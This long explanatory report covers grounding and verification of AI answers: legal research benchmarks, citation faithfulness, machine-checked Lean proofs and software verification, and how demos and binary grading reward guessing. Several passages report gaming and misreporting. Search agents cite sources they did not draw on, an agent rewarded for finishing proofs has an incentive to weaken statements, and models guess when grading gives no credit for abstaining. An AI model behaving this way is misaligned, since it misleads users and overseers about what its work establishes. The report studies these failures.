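In October 2025 the evaluation company Vals AI put 200 US legal research questions to three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a group of lawyers. In its report, *VLAIR* (2025), accuracy made up half of each score. All four AI products scored higher than the lawyers and had scores within four points of one another, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). According to a Business Wire press release about Alexi, the tool's accuracy was 80%, against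 71% for the lawyers, and it was 8% more likely than ChatGPT to cite valid primary law. Alexi's advantage over ChatGPT may therefore be more in its sources than its answers.

The lawyers' score provides a comparison that the older study by Magesh and colleagues lacked, since they did not test any lawyers. An error rate that sounds alarming may still be lower than that of lawyers. But *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* notes that the products had trouble with questions that covered several jurisdictions or asked for specific citations. The test also gives no new figures for Lexis or Westlaw. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results made public.

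Court records show that AI products with good sources can still produce bad filings. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) describes an April 2026 decision in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Thomson Reuters product. The brief cited only real cases but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. The lawyer had left staff to supervise the AI's work.

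*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Lawyers and people representing themselves are also using AI tools more, so these counts don't show that the tools are getting worse. Many of the cases involve general chatbots that don't draw on a legal database.

### Citations the model did not use

Legal tests measure whether a source supports a claim, but not whether the model took the claim from that source. Wallat and colleagues drew this distinction with the example of Berlin. When they tested for it, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

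Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control missing from the earlier method and found that, on questions based on Wikipedia, about one citation in seven was unfaithful. They also tested three search agents whose training rewarded correct answers. Two were as unfaithful as the model they came from, and one was slightly worse. This makes sense because a correct answer earns the same reward wherever the model got it. The experiments used fairly small models because they ran on free computing, and leading models may behave differently.

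Unfaithful citations are a particular problem for the engineer, who needs to know what will happen when the documents change. If the company cuts leave from 20 weeks to 16, a chatbot that uses the policy will give the new figure, but one that answers from memory may still say 20 and cite the new policy. An engineer can test for this before release by changing a number in a passage and checking whether the answer changes.

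### Unsupported claims in conversational search

Popular chatbots now search the web for many questions, and their builders don't control the web's content. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They also sent 1,000 of the users' prompts directly to recent models from the same four companies. They split the answers that used search into single claims and had a language model check each one against the web pages. People agreed with this checker 93% of the time.

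The citation right after a claim supported it in only 30–46% of cases. Many other claims were supported by another cited page or by a page that the chatbot had fetched but not cited. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, the support for 14–53% of all claims was on uncited pages. Engineers could fix much of this problem by keeping better track of sources, since the chatbots had already found the evidence.

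At least 15–20% of claims had no support on any page the chatbot had fetched. These claims were also less accurate, averaging 2.84 out of 5 for factuality on ChatGPT, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported. A language model also gave these scores, and it matched human ratings less closely on factuality. Missing support is therefore a useful warning sign, but many unsupported claims are true.

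Searching did not always help. For prompts on which each model had chosen to search, Amani and colleagues also collected answers with search turned off. Searching raised GPT-5.3-chat's factuality score from 2.81 to 3.50 but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 3.41 to 3.29.

### One misleading document

An answer can cite its sources accurately and still be wrong if the cited document is wrong. *DRNoise* (2026) tests research agents on 100 questions for which no single document states the answer. One question asks which supplier had a current safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. An agent can work out that it was Brindle Components by combining certificate dates with delivery records. The researchers then add one ordinary-looking trade review that names a different supplier, and leave all the true records in place.

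This one document reduced the accuracy of four capable models by 66 to 88 percentage points. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 96% to 26%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 89% to 1%. GPT-5.4 found at least one true record every time, but it stopped after an average of 4.5 searches instead of 7.1. When the researchers gave it all the records along with the false review, it got 91% right, so it could evaluate the evidence well enough once it had all of it.

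Telling GPT-5.4 to verify what it found raised its accuracy only from 12% to 28%. More specific instructions to check summaries against the underlying records raised it to as much as 67%, but those instructions describe the trap fairly precisely. The test is also harsh because only the false answer is stated directly. When a document stating the true answer replaced some of the indirect records, accuracy rose to 63%. On the open web, agents will often find the true answer stated directly, though false summaries are common there too.

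A citation checker would have approved most of these wrong answers, because the false review does support them.

### Automatic citation checks

The simplest check is whether a cited page exists. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten models and agents. Between 3% and 13% were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, which suggests that the models invented them, although some may have been real pages that nobody archived. They also wrote a link checker in 83 lines of code and let three newer models use it to correct their own answers. Dead links fell from 5–16% to less than 1%. Few improvements to a RAG system take so little work, but a working link can still lead to an irrelevant page.

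Checking whether a source supports the claim it is cited for is much harder. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five automatic verifiers on the same AI-written answers about scientific papers. The share of citations flagged as unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the verifier. On examples that people had labelled, the most lenient verifier accepted 90% of the sound citations but caught only 54% of the unsound ones. The strictest caught 97% of the unsound citations but accepted only 25% of the sound ones.

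The verifiers also flagged different citations. In comparisons between three of them, 60–80% of the citations that one flagged passed another's check. A vendor's claim that "97% of our citations check out" therefore means little unless the vendor names the verifier and shows how its results compare with human judgement.

### Guaranteeing a catch rate

An engineer can still get a guarantee from an imperfect verifier by calibrating it on human labels. The verifier gives each citation a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning that support is more likely. The engineer collects n citations that people have judged unsupported, sorts their scores from lowest to highest and calculates

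k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

where α is the share of unsupported citations that the engineer is willing to miss. The kth score becomes the threshold, and the system flags every new citation that scores at or below it.

With 99 labelled examples and α = 0.1, k is 90. If a new unsupported citation is of the same kind as the 99, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th-lowest of the 99 scores. This holds however bad the verifier is, but a bad verifier will also flag many sound citations, which people then have to review.

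Labeling is the expensive part. If 5% of a system's citations are unsupported, people have to judge about 2,000 citations to find 99 bad ones. The formula works with as few as nine bad citations for a 90% target, but the catch rate then depends heavily on which nine are used.

The examples also have to resemble the system's real mistakes. Goo and colleagues used an existing set of questions about research papers in which people had marked the supporting passages, and treated other passages from the same paper as unsupported. Most of these were obviously irrelevant. A threshold that caught 90% of these passages caught only 37% of a harder set, in which the cited passage was on the right topic but didn't support the claim. Calibrating on realistic mistakes restores the guarantee, but people then have more flagged citations to review. A threshold set on the easy examples had flagged only about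 3% of citations from one research agent and 6% from another.

### Whether checking uses up the time saved

Vendors market these tools as time-savers. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) quotes Westlaw's promise that its 50-state surveys "save hours or even days", and LexisNexis's claim that its own do weeks of research "in minutes". Magesh and colleagues describe a dilemma for lawyers, who lose much of the time saved if they check every statement and citation by hand, but neglect a professional duty if they don't.

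The graduate students who annotated sentences for Hirsch and colleagues took about ten minutes per sentence to decide whether it was properly supported and, if not, what had gone wrong. At that rate, a 40-claim report takes almost seven hours to check. Their task was more detailed than an ordinary reader's, but reading a court decision could easily take more than ten minutes. A report that takes a day to check still saves time if the research would otherwise have taken two weeks, but not if it would have taken an afternoon.

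Some of this work would be necessary anyway. A careful lawyer who finds cases by hand also reads them before citing them. Someone who uses a plain chatbot also has to check its claims, and must first find sources to check them against. So although RAG costs more to build than a plain chatbot, it can make each claim quicker to check, especially if the citation leads to the exact passage rather than to a 60-page opinion.

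One public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) found that the Westlaw and Lexis tools often cited cases that did not support the tools' answers, which became clear only on reading the cases. Another asked ChatGPT for a section of the Washington State code. Its first answer was wrong, but the lawyer found the right section fairly quickly by giving ChatGPT some supervision. These tools save the most time on questions like this one, because a section of a code is slow to find but quick to read.

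## Answers that come with a machine-checked proof

Citation checkers disagree because they have to judge whether a passage supports a sentence. Mathematics leaves much less to judgement, because mathematicians can write a proof in which every step applies a fixed rule, and a small program can then check each step. This is the strictest kind of grounding, but until recently it was extremely slow.

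### How a proof assistant works

A *proof assistant* is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Many AI projects use one called Lean. This is a tiny Lean theorem, which says that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_sum (a b m n : Nat)
    (ha : a = 2 * m) (hb : b = 2 * n) :
    a + b = 2 * (m + n) := by
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

Everything before `:= by` is the statement. If a is twice some whole number m, and b is twice some whole number n, then a + b is twice m + n. The last line is the proof, and `rw` is short for "rewrite". Lean replaces a with 2m and b with 2n, then uses the library theorem `Nat.mul_add` to multiply out the right-hand side. Both sides are now 2m + 2n, so Lean accepts the proof.

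If the author leaves `hb` out of the proof, Lean gets stuck at 2m + b = 2m + 2n and rejects the proof, even though the theorem is true. Changing the claim to a + b = 2(m + n) + 1 makes it false, so Lean will reject any proof of it.

Lean accepts a proof only if its *kernel*, a fairly small program, has checked a fully written-out version of it. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense, because the checker will reject the proof and make the model try again. The model's mistakes waste computing time but don't reach the reader.

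An author can still mislead people with a Lean proof by adding an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof, or by putting assumptions before the theorem that contradict each other. Rute (2025) warned of both in a Lean discussion forum, and thought that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so an added axiom is easy to spot, but contradictory assumptions take more care to find.

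### The Olympiad comparison

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school pupils six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two formal systems on that year's problems, which people had first translated for them. AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, solved three problems, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved a geometry problem. Their combined score was one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof was slow partly because it generated many variants of a hard problem and trained itself on them before solving the original.

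A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI read the problems in English and wrote their solutions in ordinary prose, within the time limit.

| Year | System | Form of answer | Score out of 42 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Formal | 28 (silver) | Minutes for one problem, up to three days for others |
| 2025 | Google's Gemini Deep Think | Prose | 35 (gold) | Contest limit |
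| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | Prose | 35 (gold) | Contest limit |
| 2025 | ByteDance's Seed-Prover | Formal | 30 (silver) | Three days |

Given enough time, formal systems could solve as many problems in 2025. Seed-Prover reached five of the six after the contest. In *Data Story · AI × Formal Verification*, pavankumart18 notes that Harmonic's Aristotle also proved five in Lean. The article also describes how a developer with no Lean experience then got a checked proof of a 1977 Olympiad problem from Claude Code in a single session.

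These results are decent evidence that machine-checked proofs take longer to produce, though the systems also differed in their underlying models and probably in how much computing they used. The delay was shrinking by the end of the year. On the Putnam, a six-hour exam for university students, Axiom Math's Lean prover solved 8 of the 12 problems by the deadline and the other 4 over the following days, according to wal.sh's *AxiomProver* (2026).

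The times also exclude marking. Experienced mathematicians had to read the prose solutions to check them, while Lean had already checked the formal ones.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which took Wiles a year to fix. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began leading a community effort to translate the proof into Lean, which mathematicians expected to take years.

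In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents finished formalizing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the proof has 13 million lines and about 29,500 intermediate theorems, and that the agents wrote about six billion tokens to produce it. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a shared map of which theorems depended on which others.

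Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people occasionally suggested priorities but wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem. Before AI agents tried to prove an intermediate statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true, which caught several false ones early. Two external checkers then examined the finished proof. It uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and its statement matches the one already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, so it proves the full theorem without extra assumptions.

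Writing formal proofs can also help a model find new results. Anthropic says that Claude now often writes Lean alongside a new proof, and seems to use the partial proofs to test whether its ideas work. In such cases, at least some of the time spent on formal proof is useful before anyone reads the answer.

### Errors in the enormous theorem

The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, much as the periodic table lists the elements. Every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. About 100 mathematicians proved this in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages.

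Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a complete Lean version of 43.1 million lines, which AI agents had written in 24 days. The company's engineers and mathematicians directed the agents, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, credits 31 people. The project therefore took much more human labour than "24 days" suggests.

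Most of the errors the project found in the published work were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were more significant. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. Axiom's proof avoids the flaw by taking a different route. Specialists had relied on the published work for decades, so the extra strictness seems justified.

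The statement of the classification of finite simple groups needs more careful checking than that of Fermat's Last Theorem, which anyone who knows arithmetic can read. Stating the classification in Lean requires defining all 18 families and all 26 exceptions, and a mistake in any definition would make it a different theorem.

### What people proved about seL4

Engineers can use the same method on software by proving that a program has some property on every input. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware and keeps other programs apart). *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives the usual figures of 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. The kernel's developers estimated in 2009 that about nine of those person-years had gone into general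 tools and libraries, which a second project could reuse.

The main result is *functional correctness*, meaning that the code behaves exactly as specified for every input. Later proofs showed that the kernel enforces security. In August 2026 Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the proofs, finished a security proof for AArch64, the type of processor in most phones. The proof shows that a program running on seL4 can't learn information without authorisation. All these proofs rest on listed assumptions, such as that the hardware works correctly.

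### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presented a project with the company Theorem that covered 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. The project began with the libraries' existing *fuzz tests*, which feed a library huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether it crashes.

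A fuzz test can try only a tiny sample of a program's possible inputs. There are about 10²⁴ inputs of just ten bytes, and a computer trying a million per second would need 38 billion years to test them all. Claude proved that programs built from 239 fuzz tests would exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, and along the way Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

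This guarantee is much weaker than seL4's. A library that decompresses files could return the wrong file every time without crashing. The proofs also cover only the parts of each library that the tests call, and they assume a program that does one thing at a time on a RISC-V processor. Most phones and servers have other processors, so the compiled programs they run are not the ones in the proofs. For one piece of code, the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression software, Claude proved that the code follows the published standard, which is closer to functional correctness.

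So the 20 person-years and the few weeks were spent on different tasks. Much of the time saved came from using AI to write the proofs, but some came from tackling an easier problem. The fuzz tests also saved people from having to work out from scratch what each library was supposed to do.

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 project by Google DeepMind, took on a harder task and proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages. AI agents wrote 6.5 million lines of proof without help, but people guided the agent that wrote the specifications. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions, which readers have to trust. That is far less to review than the proof itself, but still three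 times as long as seL4's code.

### A specification that a useless program satisfies

Suppose a hospital wants a program that sorts its waiting list by urgency, with 1 as the most urgent. An engineer writes this specification:

for every position i, output[i] ≤ output[i + 1].

A good program returns 1, 2, 3 when given the list 3, 1, 2. But a program that always returns an empty list also satisfies the specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order. Lean would accept a proof that this program is correct, even though a hospital that ran it on its patient list would get back an empty list.

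The engineer might add that the output must be as long as the input, but a program that returns 1, 1, 1 satisfies that too. The specification must require every value to appear in the output exactly as many times as in the input. Even that doesn't determine which of two equally urgent patients goes first, and the hospital probably wants the one who has waited longer. It also doesn't require the program to finish before the clinic opens.

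The no-crash property has the same weakness. A library that rejected every file would satisfy it, so somebody has to check that the libraries still work properly after Claude's repairs.

Experts make mistakes like these too. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit a set of 161 programming tasks with specifications in Lean. They found arguable errors in 80 specifications that the set's creators had accepted. The audit suggests that although AI can write bad specifications, it can also catch many of them.

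*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example of how an AI system can mistranslate a statement into Lean. Researchers gave a translation model the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). The model's Lean version made x a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. The paper adds that an agent rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but the example is easy to check by hand.

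They also point out that a proof about a model's description of a program may not apply to the program itself. Asked to describe Etcd, a widely used database, Claude essentially reproduced a specification from the research paper on which Etcd is based. This description passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd's code. The library and Signal projects reduced this risk by working on compiled machine code.

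Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to say which properties of software they have verified instead of calling it "formally verified". Keles also thinks the method suits some software better than others, since engineers can define what a database should do far more precisely than what makes a good user interface. Better AI will help less with defining what software should do than with writing proofs. XCON's factories did not want it to add missing parts to orders, so a proof that it always added them would have verified behavior they didn't want.

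### Certainty without understanding

Reading Claude's Fermat proof at one line per second would take five months without sleep. Even the agents that wrote it had trouble describing it. When a human reviewer commented on one major part hours after they finished it, Claude had to reread the statements to work out which of two known arguments the proof had followed.

None of this makes the theorem less certain, but mathematicians also read proofs to learn why a theorem is true and to find ideas they can use elsewhere. Millions of lines of machine-written Lean are poor for both purposes. Anthropic says a formal proof should not replace an explanation people can understand, and it published a written walk-through with the code. Lean can't check whether such a walk-through is clear or describes the proof accurately.

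## Why opaque systems do better in demonstrations

An untrustworthy system can do well in a product demonstration because viewers usually have only a few minutes and no easy way to check its answers. They see cases the presenter chose, notice whether the system answers, and judge how well supported the answers look. The proof assistant Lean, by contrast, checks every step of a proof before anyone relies on it.

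### Chosen cases

Suppose a system fails one time in five. A presenter who tries it beforehand and keeps five cases that worked will show the audience 100% success. A company that then uses the system 1,000 times a day will get about 200 failures daily.

Even an honest presenter can mislead an audience by showing only five cases. If a system works on 80% of cases, five chosen at random have a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of all working. The audience would have to watch 14 random cases to have at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

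Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving cars from 2017 to 2022, described this problem in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In about 2014, an early Waymo car drove him around Palo Alto perfectly. He thought a product was very close, but it still took a long time. He calls the work between a demonstration and a product a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. Karpathy says each nine takes the same amount of work.

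| Success rate | Failures at 1,000 uses a day | Chance that five random cases all work |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 33% |
| 90% | 100 | 59% |
| 99% | 10 | 95% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 99.5% |

Karpathy's rule of thumb is that each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, so going from 99% to 99.9% takes as much work as getting to 90% did. Nobody has measured whether this is true. An audience that sees five cases will almost never notice the difference between 99% and 99.9%. He also thinks the gap between demo and product is widest where failures have serious consequences, as in driving or in software that stores people's Social Security numbers.

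Readable systems have the same gap. DEC's factories were still reporting frequent problems with XCON more than a year after McDermott demonstrated it.

A presenter can choose flattering cases for a readable system too, but the audience can still learn something about the cases the presenter leaves out. A doctor who looked at the pneumonia model's graph for asthma would know that the model was unsafe for patients with asthma, even if none of the five patients in the demonstration had it. If the model were a neural network, the doctor couldn't learn this from five good predictions.

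### Watson, from *Jeopardy!* to cancer

IBM's Watson won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, in one of the most famous demonstrations in the history of AI. The Texas Tribune (2013) reported from a news conference that Watson's "new problem to solve" was cancer. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston was using it to power the Oncology Expert Advisor, a program that would read patients' records and the medical literature and help doctors choose treatments.

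*Jeopardy!* was a fairer test than most demonstrations, because IBM didn't choose the clues. But answering clues is a different task from choosing cancer treatments. A clue has one short answer, and the host says immediately whether a contestant is right, whereas a cancer patient's record is long and messy, and doctors may not find out for months whether they chose the right treatment.

Texas Medical Center's *IBM Watson Joins MD Anderson in Cancer Fight* (2014) compared the project to the moon landing and printed a photograph of a leukaemia specialist who, according to the caption, "uses" Watson while consulting with patients. *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum* reports that University of Texas auditors found that, as of September 2016, the system was not in clinical use and had not been piloted outside MD Anderson. The photograph may show a pilot test, but many readers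 would have assumed that Watson was already helping to treat patients.

By then the hospital had spent $62.1 million, according to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin's abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn't follow standard procedures* (2017). About $39 million went to IBM and most of the rest to the consulting firm PwC. The trade publication CIO reports that the university paid almost all of it without its board's approval. The project also had a technical problem that few people watching a quiz show would think to ask about. MD Anderson had moved to a new patient records system, and nobody had upgraded Watson to work with it, so Watson couldn't use current patients' data, according to Open Minds' *University Of Texas Ends Cancer Collaboration Project With IBM*.

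Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold* points out that the auditors did not evaluate the system's scientific or functional capabilities, so the audit is not evidence that Watson gave bad medical advice. The article also reports that IBM called the pilot "a success". According to Xconomy's *UT's Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*, the university was looking for new partners for the project and had not excluded IBM.

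Watson's opacity probably had little to do with the failure, because a readable system with the same contracts and the same outdated link to patient records would have failed too. A related product, Watson for Oncology, showed doctors evidence for each recommendation but did not explain how it had reached the recommendation, according to a STAT News report that Best Practice AI quotes. That makes it a grounded black box, like a chatbot that cites its sources.

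### How scoring rewards guesses

On *Jeopardy!*, a contestant who buzzes in and answers wrong loses money, so it is sometimes better to stay silent. Most tests of AI have no such penalty. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the vast majority of language model tests use binary grading, which gives a point for a right answer and nothing for anything else.

Suppose two systems are given 100 questions, and both answer the same 60 correctly. On the remaining 40, one guesses and gets 10 right, while the other abstains.

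| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy score | Score with one point off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 |
| Abstainer | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

The system that guesses has no more information than the one that abstains, but it scores ten points higher on accuracy. With a penalty of one point per error, it scores 20 points lower. Any penalty above a third of a point per error would put the abstaining system ahead.

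Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that binary grading, which gives no credit for "I don't know", is a large part of why models still make things up. Developers want high scores on the main leaderboards, so they train models to do well on tests. Kalai and colleagues asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and in three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. Guessing makes sense under binary grading because a random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" always scores zero.

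Their remedy is to penalise errors and to tell the model in advance how confident it should be before it answers. If a model has probability p of being right and loses k points for an error, its expected score for answering is

p − k(1 − p).

Abstaining scores zero, so answering is worthwhile only when this is positive, which means when p is greater than k/(1 + k). Suppose the tester wants the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. Setting

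k = t/(1 − t)

achieves this, because k/(1 + k) is then equal to t. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of one point, 75% needs three points and 90% needs nine. (The paper gives the penalty for 75% as two, which seems to be a slip.)

The right threshold depends on the user. If a correct citation saves a lawyer one hour and a false one takes nine hours to fix, the lawyer should want a threshold of 90%. Someone looking for birthday party ideas can accept a much lower one.

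Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the main tests, because adding a few tests for hallucination would leave all the others rewarding guesses. Developers can also change what they reward in training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that gave models some reward for saying "I don't know". A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without badly hurting performance, particularly in larger models. A model trained this way may still look worse in a demonstration that counts only right answers.

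### How often leading models guess

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge that does penalise errors. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* takes one point off for each wrong answer and nothing for declining, and gives the result on a scale from −100 to 100. It also reports a "hallucination rate":

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

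In the example above, the guesser's rate is 100% and the abstainer's is 0%. The rate shows how often a model that lacks the answer gives a wrong one anyway, but not whether the model was guessing or was sure of its mistake.

Leading models differ greatly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, gives rates of 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol at 55%. OpenAI's rate had improved earlier in the autumn, from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Its newest models do slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra.

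In September, two real models had results close to those in the worked example, on an earlier set of questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra answered 63% of questions correctly and Argon 50%. After the penalty for errors, they scored 43 and 42. A presenter who counted only right answers could have shown GPT-6 Astra clearly ahead, but a buyer who minds a wrong answer as much as they value a right one would have had almost no reason to prefer it.

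A one-point penalty suits a user who needs only 50% confidence. Many of the people who want grounded systems need much more, and for them the ranking can change completely. Here the last two columns apply heavier penalties to the published results for three models, so they are approximate:

| Model | Right | Wrong | One-point penalty | Three-point penalty | Nine-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
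| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 4.6% | 54 | 44 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2.1% | 46 | 42 | 29 |

With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, Claude Fable 5.2 leads easily because it answers so many questions correctly, even though its scores imply that it gives a wrong answer instead of declining on more than half of the rest. With a three-point penalty the models are about level, and with a nine-point penalty the model with the fewest correct answers wins. The nine-point result is somewhat unfair to Fable, which might have declined more often if the instructions had mentioned that penalty.

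All of these models are black boxes, so an opaque system doesn't have to guess. Any system that declines to answer, including a hard-grounded one, is at a disadvantage in demonstrations. A readable model for tables, such as an explainable boosting machine (EBM), avoids this disadvantage because it gives every patient a score.

### Answers that look well supported

Measuring accuracy requires someone to check the answers. An audience that can't check them may notice only that the system that guessed answered 100 questions and the one that abstained when unsure answered 60.

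Citations give an audience something to check, but an AI search engine with less accurate citations can still seem more useful. In 2023, researchers had people examine answers from four early engines: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences. The engines whose answers people found more useful had lower citation precision, meaning a smaller share of their citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The correlation between perceived usefulness and precision was −0.96, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

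That correlation is strong but rests on only four systems. If the two measures were unrelated, a sample of four would still show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 4% of the time. A plausible explanation is that staying close to its sources makes an engine's answers stiffer and less complete. All four systems are long out of date, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

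There is much more data in Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*. They built a public website where a visitor asked a question, saw answers from two anonymous AI models that could search the web, and voted for the better one. In seven weeks they collected 12,652 votes on 13 models. They then estimated how different features of an answer related to its chance of winning, using a standard formula for contests between pairs:

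P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + βd)).

Here a and b are the general strengths of models A and B, d is the normalised amount by which A's answer exceeds B's on some feature, and β measures how much that feature matters. For the number of citations, β was 0.209. If the two models are equally strong and A's answer is one unit ahead on citations, A's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 55%.

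Miroyan and colleagues also tested whether the content of citations affected votes. For about 800 conversations, they had a language model open each cited page and judge whether it supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Supporting citations had a β of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. Either kind raises the chance of winning an even contest to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

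Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as relevant ones were, presumably because most voters never opened the links. This is a problem for anyone who has paid for verification in a RAG system, because a rival can attach plausible links at a fraction of the cost and look just as good.

However, the study is correlational. Longer answers also won more votes, and voters may have liked something else about heavily cited answers, such as broader coverage. Miroyan and colleagues also didn't test how people react when a system withholds an answer it can't support, which is the most distinctive thing a hard-grounded system does.

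Another of their experiments is more encouraging for grounding. They entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in an ordinary chatbot contest, with and without web search, and hid the citations. Voters had no clear preference overall (143 votes for the version with search, 156 for the version without, and 245 ties), but when they asked for a fact, they preferred the version that had searched. Searching tends to produce exact dates, names and figures, which people seem to value even when they can't see the sources. So real evidence can win votes, at least when it makes the answer more specific.

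### Selling a short list of rules

Rudin's rules for predicting arrests would fit on an index card, so a court official who saw them in a demonstration could start using them the next day without paying anyone. Rudin argues that companies therefore have a reason to prefer black boxes, which they can keep secret and charge for, even when a few rules predict just as well. The rules were about as accurate as COMPAS on the Florida data, and courts still paid for COMPAS. When such a score is wrong, the harm also falls mainly on defendants and the public, not on the company that sells it.

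The audience also can't see the work that went into a short list. An engineer may have searched a huge number of possible lists and spent weeks with specialists to find one that is both short and accurate, but the result is a few lines that look as if anyone could have written them. A large neural network looks impressive even when it performs no better.

I think this argument is right about the incentive, but readable systems are easier to sell than it implies. Fair, Isaac made a successful business out of scorecards whose points anyone could add up. Its customers were lenders, who had to give reasons when they refused someone credit. They were also paying for the data and the work of building and updating the scorecards, which they couldn't easily copy from a demonstration.

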